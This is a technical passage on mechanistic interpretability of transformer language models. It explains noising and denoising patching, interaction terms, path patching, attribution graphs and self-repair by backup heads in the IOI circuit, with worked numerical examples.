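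The choice between denoising and noising determines the background against which the component acts. The denoising effect is what M contributes while the rest of the network processes the corrupted prompt, and the noising effect is what it contributes while the rest processes the clean one. The clean background seems more relevant to how much the model relies on a head when it performs the task, while the corrupted background is better for testing whether a head's output carries the answer by itself. Averaging the two effects would split INT equally between the component and the bypass, but it would give L9H9 a score of 1.43, which doesn't describe its contribution in either background.

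### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the interaction as information about how a component works, following a suggestion from medical statistics. Although they call the denoising effect pure, they don't recommend using it alone or trying to get rid of INT.

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argues that researchers too often regard mediated interaction as a nuisance, and compares two simplified diseases. In the first, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it is dangerous only while the reflux continues. In the second, heavy radiation permanently damages the gonads and causes infertility even after exposure ends. Both effects pass through a mediator, but only the first depends on an interaction between the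 mediator and the exposure. The difference matters to a doctor because removing the exposure after the damage has occurred helps only in the first case.

L5H5 resembles the inflammation. Its clean output affects the answer only when the rest of the network is processing the kind of prompt that produced it. An experimenter who saw only the noising effect of 1.082 would know that the head matters, but not that its effect depends on what the rest of the network is processing.

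The IOI results support the idea that INT is informative. Among heads with a clear effect, its sign largely follows the groups that Wang and colleagues identified by other means. It is negative for all three name movers and positive for the S-inhibition, induction, duplicate token and previous token heads. Ranking heads by noising effect alone or denoising effect alone also misses some that rank high on the other. The nine induction, duplicate token and previous token heads are all in the top 26 by noising effect, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by denoising effect. Four of the backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

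An experimenter could make INT small by choosing nearly identical prompts, but the ranking could then miss relevant components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of replacing them, INT almost disappeared and the noising and denoising rankings nearly matched. But all four induction heads, including L5H5, dropped out of the top 26 because both sentences contain a repeated name. Agreement between the two rankings therefore doesn't guarantee that they are complete.

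It is less clear how much researchers could learn from INT about an unfamiliar model. Four different groups of heads share the pattern of a positive INT and a small denoising effect, so the pattern narrows down a head's role without identifying it. Heads also vary within groups. The backup head L9H7 has an INT of 0.181, although most of its group have negative values. The pattern was easy to recognise because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that where a function is spread over many components, the INT values will mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. A more modest use of INT is to warn that a component's importance depends on the choice of background. This is the case when INT is large compared with the effects themselves, and a study should then report both effects, which takes one more forward pass per component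 for each pair of prompts.

### Interactions among several components

INT compares one component with everything around it, so it cannot show which other components are involved. For that, an experimenter has to patch several at once. Let Y(S) be the output on the clean prompt when every component in the set S has its corrupted value, so that Y(∅), with nothing patched, is just Y(a). The *cross-interaction* of two components A and B is

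xINT(A, B) = Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y({A, B}) − Y(∅).

Rearranging the terms gives

joint noising effect = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + xINT(A, B).

So xINT is the amount by which the noising effect of A changes once B is corrupted, and the same is true with A and B exchanged. Each component matters more when the other is corrupted if xINT is positive, and less if it is negative.

For example, two early MLPs in GPT-2 small interact on the Greater-Than task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each MLP's output with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01. Replacing MLP1 alone lowered their performance measure by 0.374, and replacing MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, for a total of 0.891. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107. The difference of 0.216 is the cross-interaction between the two MLPs, so adding their separate scores understates their joint effect.

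Redundancy makes INT negative and xINT positive, so their signs are easy to confuse. Suppose A and B work in parallel, nothing else differs between the prompts, and the output is 1 if at least one of them has its clean value and 0 otherwise.

- Corrupting A in the clean run costs nothing, and restoring A in the corrupted run gains 1. INT for A is 0 − 1 = −1.
- Corrupting either one alone costs nothing, but corrupting both costs 1. Their xINT is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

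In this case B is A's entire bypass. Corrupting B alone is then the same as restoring A in the corrupted run, so the two definitions give xINT(A, B) = −INT(A) for any output function. The signs are opposite because INT is positive when a component's effect is larger in a clean background, while xINT is positive when its effect is larger after part of that background has been corrupted.

In a real network the bypass contains much more than one partner, so a negative INT doesn't show that two particular heads are redundant. Three of the backup heads that resemble name movers have negative INT, but their cross-interaction with the name movers as a group is at most 0.02 in absolute value.

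A positive INT can also mean different things. The induction heads and the negative name movers all have positive INT, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. When the S-inhibition head L8H6 is already corrupted, the noising effect of the induction head L5H5 falls from 1.08 to 0.58, because L8H6 is one of the heads that use L5H5's signal. Their xINT is −0.503. Corrupting L8H6 also halves the harm done by the negative name mover L10H7, whose noising effect goes from −1.25 to −0.62. This xINT is positive, at 0.630, only because the effect that shrinks is negative. Interpreting the sign of xINT therefore requires knowing the signs of the separate effects.

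For larger sets, the definition extends by alternately adding and subtracting the outputs for every subset:

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R), summed over all subsets R of T,

where |T| is the number of components in T. For three components, this is the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting the three separate effects and the three pairwise interactions. The noising effect of any set C is then

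Σ noising effects + Σ xINT(T) = Σ denoising effects + Σ INT + Σ xINT(T).

The sums of noising effects, denoising effects and INT run over the components in C, and the sums of xINT run over every subset T of C with at least two members. The equation holds for any output function because it only rearranges the outputs of patched runs. It also applies to the knockouts researchers use to evaluate whole circuits.

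The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of components. Measuring the joint effect of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit takes one patched run per pair of prompts, but that effect could be divided among about 67 million subsets of two or more heads.

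## How path-specific effects are computed in a network

When an experimenter patches a whole component, every later component that reads from it receives the new value, so the experimenter can't tell from the result which of them carries the effect. An S-inhibition head, for example, might change the answer by redirecting the name movers or by some other route. To find out, the experimenter has to give the patched value to some of the later components and the original value to the others.

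### Patching one edge

An *edge* connects a component (the sender) to one of its readers (the receiver). In the five-node network, M has edges to D and to Y. The experimenter can corrupt M → D alone in the clean run as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save every value. M is 2 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one.
2. Recompute D with the corrupted value of M and the clean value of the stream. D becomes (2 + 1)² = 9 instead of 16.
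3. Run the clean prompt again with D set to 9. Y still reads the clean value of M, so the output is 2 + 2 + 9 = 13.

The output falls by 7. Corrupting M → Y alone lowers it by 1, and the two losses add up to M's noising effect of 8. They add up because Y is a sum of its inputs, and would not if Y multiplied M by D.

A transformer has many components between a sender and a distant receiver, and the experimenter has to decide what happens to them. Wang and colleagues, who introduced path patching in their study of the IOI circuit, used four forward passes:

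1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other attention head held at its clean value. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute, and save the value that the receiver would have.
4. Run the clean prompt with only the receiver set to that saved value. Everything after it recomputes.

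The fall in the logit difference measures the effect of the sender along routes to the receiver that pass through no other attention head. These include routes through MLPs, because the third pass lets the MLPs respond to the sender. Freezing the MLPs too would exclude those routes. The measurement also covers every route from the receiver to the output, since the fourth pass freezes nothing.

### Giving every path its own input

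Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the technique from single edges to any set of complete paths. Their procedure, *Treeify*, looks for a part of the network whose output has several readers, and gives each reader its own copy of that part and of everything that feeds into it. It repeats this until nothing has more than one reader. Their two-layer example from earlier computes

Y(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

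1. The stream after f₀, which is f₀(x) + x, has two readers: f₁ and the output. Each gets a copy.
2. Each copy uses x twice, once as the input to f₀ and once directly. Each use gets its own copy of x.

The network now has four inputs, one for each path:

Y(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

If all four are equal, this is the original network. To corrupt one path, the experimenter changes only the input at its start.

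Suppose that f₀(x) = x and f₁(z) = z², and that x is 2 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one. This is the five-node network again, with f₀ as M and f₁ as D, so the clean output is 20 and the corrupted output is 6. Patching one path at a time gives:

| Path | Input changed | Output if only this path is corrupted | Loss | Output if only this path is restored | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
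| x → f₀ → f₁ → Y | x₃ | 13 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| x → f₁ → Y | x₂ | 13 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| x → f₀ → Y | x₁ | 19 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| x → Y | x₀ | 19 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The losses sum to 16 and the gains to 12, but the total effect is 14. Each sum is off by 2 because two of the paths meet inside f₁, where squaring makes the effect of one depend on the other. Splitting a network into paths therefore doesn't remove the interactions between them.

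When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt several paths at once, they use the same corrupted input for all of them. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later one reads their average. With a single corrupted input, the later component receives a value that an actual input would produce, rather than a blend of values from three different inputs. Using one input also lets the software compute repeated terms only once.

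Paths can also cancel. If f₀(x) is close to −x on the data, corrupting either x → f₀ → Y or x → Y alone can change the output a lot, but corrupting both barely changes it.

### Why edge scores mix paths

In the example, a path can go through each layer or around it, so n layers give 2ⁿ paths. A transformer has more routes per layer. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or around them all, and then through the MLP or around it, which makes 13 × 2 = 26 routes. Twelve layers give 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion paths, without counting token positions.

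A computer can quickly evaluate one chosen set of paths, but there are too many paths to test each one separately. Most automated searches therefore score edges instead, because the number of edges grows only with the square of the number of components.

The price is that an edge's score covers every path that uses the edge. Here are three ways of corrupting part of the two-layer network while the rest stays clean:

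| What the experimenter corrupts | Inputs changed | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node f₀, for all its readers | x₁ and x₃ | 12 | 8 |
| Edge from the stream after f₀ to f₁ | x₂ and x₃ | 8 | 12 |
| Path x → f₀ → f₁ → Y | x₃ | 13 | 7 |

The edge has the largest loss, but we can't tell from the score whether f₁ depends on the output of f₀ or on the original input, because both arrive along that edge. Paths can also divide after the receiver. With a third layer f₂, the edge from f₀ to f₁ would be part of one path that goes through f₂ and another that skips it.

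### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find most of the IOI circuit, working back from the output. The receiver was often only one of the inputs to an attention head. A head computes a *query* at the current token and a *key* at each token it could attend to. How well the query matches each key determines how much attention that token gets, and the tokens' *values* determine what the head copies.

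The corrupted prompts replaced all the names, and Wang and colleagues averaged each score over more than 200 pairs of prompts. For the example sentence about Mary and John, the search went as follows:

1. **Which heads affect the output directly?** Corrupting the routes from L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 caused large drops in the logit difference. These are the name movers. Corrupting L10H7 and L11H10, the negative name movers, raised it.
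2. **Which heads affect the name movers' queries?** Four did so strongly: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, the S-inhibition heads. With all four routes corrupted, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".
3. **Which heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values?** Two duplicate token heads and two induction heads did, all at the second "John". Using the S-inhibition heads' keys as receivers added three more heads of these kinds.
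4. **Which heads affect the induction heads' keys?** L2H2 and L4H11, the previous token heads.

To find what information these routes carry, Wang and colleagues replaced the whole output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. Inverting the signal about which name was repeated lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Inverting the signal about the position of the repeated name lowered it to −0.99, so the name movers rely more on position.

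Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, applied the same procedure to GPT-2 medium. They compared IOI with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same for both tasks. But on the colour task the S-inhibition heads sent an unhelpful, noisy signal, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time. Adjusting four middle-layer heads to act as they do in IOI raised accuracy to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit, which is good evidence that the traced routes were real.

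### Freezing the MLPs during causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a path-specific experiment to support their claim that MLPs recall facts. They restored the clean residual stream at one token and layer, as in ordinary causal tracing, but fixed that token's MLP outputs to their values from the corrupted run. The restored information could then reach the output only by paths that avoid those MLPs.

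Once the MLPs were frozen, restoring the stream at the last token of the subject's name no longer had an effect in the lowest layers, but it worked almost as well as before in higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between layers. Meng and colleagues conclude that an early state must be processed by the middle MLPs to have its effect, while a later state already contains their results.

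Restoring the components' own outputs supported the same conclusion. Restoring a single MLP's output had a negligible effect, but restoring those of about ten consecutive MLPs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability. Restoring the outputs of the same number of attention layers recovered 1.6 points at that token.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the freezing experiment in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Attention in the earliest layers had a strong effect of its own at the last subject token, but freezing attention there hardly changed the effect of restoring the stream. The paper suggests that the early attention recognises the words of the name as a unit and isn't an important route for recalling the fact.

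These experiments support a role for the MLPs, but the gap between the two curves does not isolate it. The gap equals the effect of the MLP paths alone only if those paths don't interact with the others. The frozen MLP outputs also come from a run in which the name was corrupted with random noise, and later layers read them together with a clean stream. Some of the lost effect could be due to this mixture rather than the missing MLP computation.

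### Adding paths to an explanation

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a standard account of *induction*, in which a model completes a repeated sequence. They studied a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. In one example, the model correctly predicts "bad" after a song lyric that ends with "I missed you so bad I missed you so".

According to the standard account, a first-layer head marks "bad" as the token that follows "so". At the second "so", an induction head in the second layer looks for a token with that mark and copies it. This implies that only a few paths into the induction heads matter:

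- the values read the token to be copied directly
- the queries read the current token directly
- the keys read the output of the previous token head

To test the account, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave these paths the actual text and gave all other paths into the model's two induction heads a random text. Paths that avoid the induction heads also received the actual text. They then measured how much the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) changed at each token across 100,000 passages. A score of 100% means that the loss didn't change at any token, while 0% means that it changed as much as when every path through the induction heads receives random text.

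The restrictions on values, queries and keys scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% separately, but only 28.2% together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in three steps:

| Explanation | Paths added | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | | 28.2% |
| Positional | Through first-layer heads that attend to the token they are on | 48.6% |
| Longer context | From the last few tokens, so that the heads can match phrases | 55.2% |
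| Repetition | Into the keys of one induction head, directly from the token to be copied | 73.5% |

They found the last addition by looking at where the explanation failed. It did badly on words such as "Newport" that had occurred before, even where induction wouldn't have helped. They propose that one of the two heads also has a general tendency to repeat earlier words, which they call parroting.

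Adding paths unsurprisingly helped, since including every path would score 100% by definition. The standard account's poor score is more informative, because researchers often describe induction heads that way. More than a quarter of the behaviour also remained unexplained, even though the model was very small.

Even a perfect score would show only that the chosen paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that determine an output by majority vote. Any set of paths that includes a majority of them scores 100%, even if it leaves out other components that also contribute to the vote.

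### Searching for single paths

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, automate the search for complete paths. (The name stands for Isolating Path Effects.) Their method passes a change along one path and holds everything else at its value in the clean run. If a path goes through components b and c, and Δ is the change in the message that enters b, then

change in b's output: Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ) − f_b(x_b)
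change in c's output: Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

where x_b and x_c are the components' clean inputs. At the end of the path, the method adds the last change to the final residual stream and computes the logits. For the path x → f₀ → f₁ → Y in the two-layer network, corrupting x changes the output of f₀ by −1. The output of f₁ then changes by (4 − 1)² − 4² = −7, so Y falls from 20 to 13, as before.

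The search starts at the output and extends a path backwards only if the path's effect so far exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path can't have a larger effect than the part already found. The assumption fails when two extensions have large effects that cancel, so the search may discard both.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method found 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered it in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which rates circuits by how well they reproduce a model's behaviour. Higher scores are better:

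| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single paths, corrupted prompt | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Single paths, removed | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Edge patching, corrupted prompt | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Random circuit | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Single paths did about as well as edges in the small model and much worse in Qwen-2.5, which has more layers. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges there. The benchmark tests single paths only indirectly, because it accepts only edge scores. To enter, they had to score each edge by summing the scores of all the paths through it, which mixes the paths together again.

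Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, look for paths that serve a general skill such as induction. They first split each MLP's output into separate parts for what it reads from attention and what it reads from the stream. An MLP isn't linear, so they need a *compensation* term for the remainder:

mlp(attention + stream) = mlp(attention) + mlp(stream) + compensation.

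The decomposition is exact with the compensation term, but the paths do not include it, and it can be large. In the two-layer network, with f₀ as the attention head and f₁ as the MLP, the MLP's clean output is 4² = 16. The two separate parts are 2² = 4 each, so the compensation term is 16 − 4 − 4 = 8.

Chen and colleagues then use an existing method to find circuits for many small groups of texts, and for two altered versions of each text designed to remove the skill. A path's score is the share of samples in which it appears in the circuit for the original text but in neither of the circuits for the altered versions. The score does not measure how much the path changes the output.

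When Chen and colleagues removed the highest-scoring paths from GPT-2 small's circuits, at most 8% of the predictions stayed the same, compared with 18% to 30% when they removed 500 random paths. But removing the highest-scoring paths for any one skill had this larger effect on the samples for every skill. For instance, removing the paths for learning from examples also disrupted predictions that needed only the previous token. Chen and colleagues argue that complex skills contain simpler ones, and 74% of the edges in their induction paths also occur in their previous-token paths. Still, the removal test shows only that the paths affect the model's predictions, not that each set is specific to one skill.

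### Paths from a single run

Some recent methods use no corrupted prompt. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes one called *Unpack*, which calculates how much each component adds directly to the right answer's logit. It then divides each component's amount among the earlier components in proportion to what they contributed to its inputs, and repeats this until all of it reaches the words of the prompt. The method uses the activations from a single ordinary run and changes none of them.

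On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Unpack recovered the main connections that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. For example, when it traced back from the name movers' queries, S-inhibition heads appeared every time and usually ranked first. But these connections ranked among the strongest only when the researchers specified whether to look at queries, keys or values.

The method's scores also depend on its rules for dividing credit. The best version ranked the correct name as the most important word in 97% of prompts, but a version that followed only keys did so in 2%. Because the method describes how the network composed one output without changing anything in the network, it can't by itself show what would happen if a component had a different value. Its scores are therefore not path-specific effects in Pearl's sense.

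The *attribution graphs* that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic also start from a single prompt. They replace the MLPs with a separately trained network of "features", most of which are inactive on any given text and many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For the prompt under study, they then:

1. hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run
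2. hold the denominators of the normalisation steps at their original values
3. add constant error terms to make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce

All interactions between features are then linear, apart from each feature's own activation threshold. The input to a feature is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error terms. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt shows three main paths, one from each word that supplies a missing letter.

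Contributions add up because freezing removes the interactions that would otherwise prevent them from adding. An attention head's output depends on how much it attends to a token multiplied by what it copies from that token. With the attention frozen, the output is proportional to what the head copies. But a feature whose only effect is to make the head attend to that token then has a contribution of zero. The error terms have no inputs, so no path can continue back through them.

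The graph also matches the model's output on the prompt exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that the graph captures the model's mechanism. Without the frozen values and error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing features in the original model. The results mostly agreed with the graphs.

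Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover part of the computation that is left out when attention patterns are frozen. Their example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph showed that the information came from the first "Sally" but not why the model's heads attended to it. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of its query and key, so they could write the score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. Part of the score came from a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed this feature in the relevant heads' keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

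Edges in the original graphs also combine all the routes through attention heads between two features, and the number of these routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream with features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer, but the contributions through MLPs are then no longer linear. The method also explains a head's attention scores but not its final attention pattern, which depends on how the scores for different tokens compare. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead identifies the signals that make a head attend to a particular pair of tokens, using one forward pass and no replacement model.

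## Downstream components that compensate for a patched one

When an experimenter corrupts a component, every later component recomputes, and some of them may make up for the loss. The corrupted component can then look unimportant when it isn't. This happens in the following network:

R = A,  M = R,  D = max(0, R − M),  Y = M + D.

The input A is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. D backs up M by adding to the output whatever part of R is missing from M. M equals R on both inputs, so D is normally 0.

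| Run | R | M, as D reads it | M, as Y reads it | D | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with M corrupted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with M corrupted only for Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with M corrupted only for D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted, with M restored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The noising effect of M is 0 because D rises from 0 to 1 as M falls from 1 to 0. The denoising effect is 1. The experimenter can measure M's direct contribution by corrupting M while holding D at its clean value, which is the same as corrupting M only for Y. The output falls to 0, so the effect along the direct path M → Y is 1. Corrupting M only for D raises the output to 2, so the effect along the path through D is −1, and the two effects cancel.

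These numbers are exact. The noising effect of zero is correct for the whole model, which gives the same output whether or not M is corrupted, but it is misleading about M, which supplies the entire output in the clean run while D supplies nothing. The noised run is also a hybrid state that no input produces, with R equal to 1 and M equal to 0. D's response therefore shows what the network can do, but not how it works on either the clean or the corrupted input.

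Patching one component at a time doesn't find D either. D is 0 on both inputs, so patching it alone changes nothing in either direction. Corrupting M and D together lowers the output from 1 to 0, so their cross-interaction is 1.

### Backup and erasure

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a later component can offset the loss of an earlier one. It may do more when the earlier one fails, as D does. Or it may routinely cancel part of the earlier component's output, so that the cancellation disappears along with the output. The paper calls this second behaviour *erasure*. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, so ablating the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda use *self-repair* for both kinds of compensation.

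The two kinds look different to someone who runs all four forward passes. Here is the backup network next to a network with erasure, both with Y = M + D:

| | Backup: D = max(0, R − M) | Erasure: D = −0.7M |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output | 1 | 0.3 |
| Noising effect of M | 0 | 0.3 |
| Denoising effect of M | 1 | 0.3 |
| Effect along M → Y | 1 | 1 |
| Effect along M → D → Y | −1 | −0.7 |
| INT | −1 | 0 |

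The network with erasure is linear, so noising and denoising give the same effect and the interaction term is zero, even though D offsets most of what M does. Equal effects therefore don't rule out compensation, and the experimenter has to measure the paths separately to find it.

### How much later layers restore

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. The first is the layer's *direct contribution*, the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token without passing through any later layer, which corresponds to the path M → Y. Both papers call this the "direct effect", but Pearl uses that term for the effect that bypasses the mediator. The second measure is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output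 with its output on other prompts.

In most layers and on most prompts, the replacement did less damage than the loss of the direct contribution alone would have done, even though it could also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer.

Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. For attention layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. At that depth, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that had been lowering the preferred token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Later attention layers played a larger part when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

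Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so self-repair can develop without it, though dropout might still encourage it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components and so favors networks that still work without them, but they didn't test this.

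Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset. They define self-repair as the direct contribution lost when a head is ablated minus the actual fall in the correct token's logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and noisy. The amount varied widely from token to token for the same head, and ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the right token's logit. Rushing and Nanda find the incompleteness somewhat reassuring for circuit research, because a few components matter far more than the rest and can still stand out after losing a large part of their measured effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely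 to be misclassified.

### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair involves no backup at all. In some Pythia models, nothing comes after the last attention heads except the final normalisation, and ablating those heads still costs less than their direct contribution. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S' and everything that remains is amplified. If the original logit is L and the head contributed d, the new logit is

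(S / S') × (L − d).

Suppose L is 15, d is 0.5 and S / S' is 1.02. The new logit is 14.79, so the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this figure as only a rough guide. Normalisation should matter less when Y is a logit difference, because it scales the logits of both answers. If Y is a difference of 3.5 instead of a logit of 15, the same d and S / S' give a loss of 0.44.

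The choice of ablation also affects normalisation. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, S / S' was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation and for all of them with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zero ablation, and suggest freezing the normalisation or using path patching.

A second source of compensation is a small number of MLP neurons that perform erasure. In a Llama-7B layer of 11,008 neurons, the most active of these restored at least 10% of one head's direct contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the top ten repairers for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

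Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, that many layers each refine the current prediction of the next token. In this account, an early component signals that a task is needed, the first head capable of the task does it, and later heads that could have done it don't because it is already done. In support, they report that the IOI backup heads copy names in other kinds of text, and start doing so on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, later components didn't seem to compensate for previous token heads or induction heads.

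*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (late 2026) divides repair into two kinds of response by later components and a part due to the final normalisation. When ten heads of GPT-2 XL were ablated, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from later components contributing more, as in the Hydra effect. The paper also found repair in Pythia-410M when the heads stayed active but their weights were crudely rounded to 4 bits, so repair doesn't require removing a head completely.

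*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is "a standing coefficient" and not something that ablation switches on. It treats each ablation as a dose on a scale where 1 leaves a component's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. The paper tests this in four instruction-tuned models and on the IOI circuit. In the network with erasure, for example, D is −0.7M whatever the value of M. The idea also applies to the backup network, where lowering M only to 0.5 raises D to 0.5. D appears dormant there because M matches R on every ordinary input.

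### The backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI backup heads by ablating all three name movers at once and looking for heads that then affected the logit difference directly. They labelled eight heads as backups, using a 2% cut-off they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave like name movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names and two attend mainly to the repeated name, "John" in the example prompt.

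Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the noising effect of each of these heads with the three name movers intact and again with all three corrupted, which gives the head's cross-interaction with them.

| Head | Behaviour | Name movers intact | Name movers corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
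| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L10H2 | Attends to both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L11H9 | Attends to both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L11H2 | Attends to the first "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers barely respond. L10H2, which isn't one of the four, rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from hurting performance to helping it. Looking at what a head does is therefore a poor way to tell whether it is a backup.

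Corrupting the name movers can't change the output of L9H0 or L9H7. Two of the name movers are also in layer 9, where all heads read the same residual stream and run in parallel, and the third is in layer 10. The corruption can only change how later components use the output of L9H0 and L9H7.

The largest response comes from the negative name mover L10H7, which is outside the backup group. Its noising effect goes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers are corrupted, a change of about 1.5. The changes for all eight backups add up to 1.06. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work on *copy suppression*, in which a head lowers the score of a token that earlier components have already promoted. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", such a head has less to suppress. Much of the compensation for the name movers therefore looks more like reduced suppression than like backup heads replacing them.

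Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the eight backups as a group in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their original values, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore helps sustain the behaviour, but this further fall is only about half of the 1.11 increase in their direct contribution, probably because other components adjust when the backups can't.

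This is consistent with the results for individual heads. The noising effects in the table add up to 0.45 with the name movers intact and 1.51 with them corrupted, a similar increase for the group. L10H2 and L11H2 account for four fifths of the increase.

Gong and colleagues use the same before-and-after comparison to search for backups. Their method ranks heads by how much the size of each head's effect grows when a chosen set of heads is removed. It scored 0.94 at identifying the eight IOI backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best ranking based only on the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

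They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. For example, suppose we add a component to the backup network that always outputs 0. Its activations match D's on both inputs, and patching either one alone has no effect. We can tell the two apart by also corrupting M, so this failure of identification comes from running too few experiments, not from a recanting witness.

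The evidence for this method outside the IOI circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests on GPT-2 small, heads whose effects grew more also tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads the method selected worked better as additions to a circuit than random heads did, but in three of those models they worked no better than the next-strongest induction heads.

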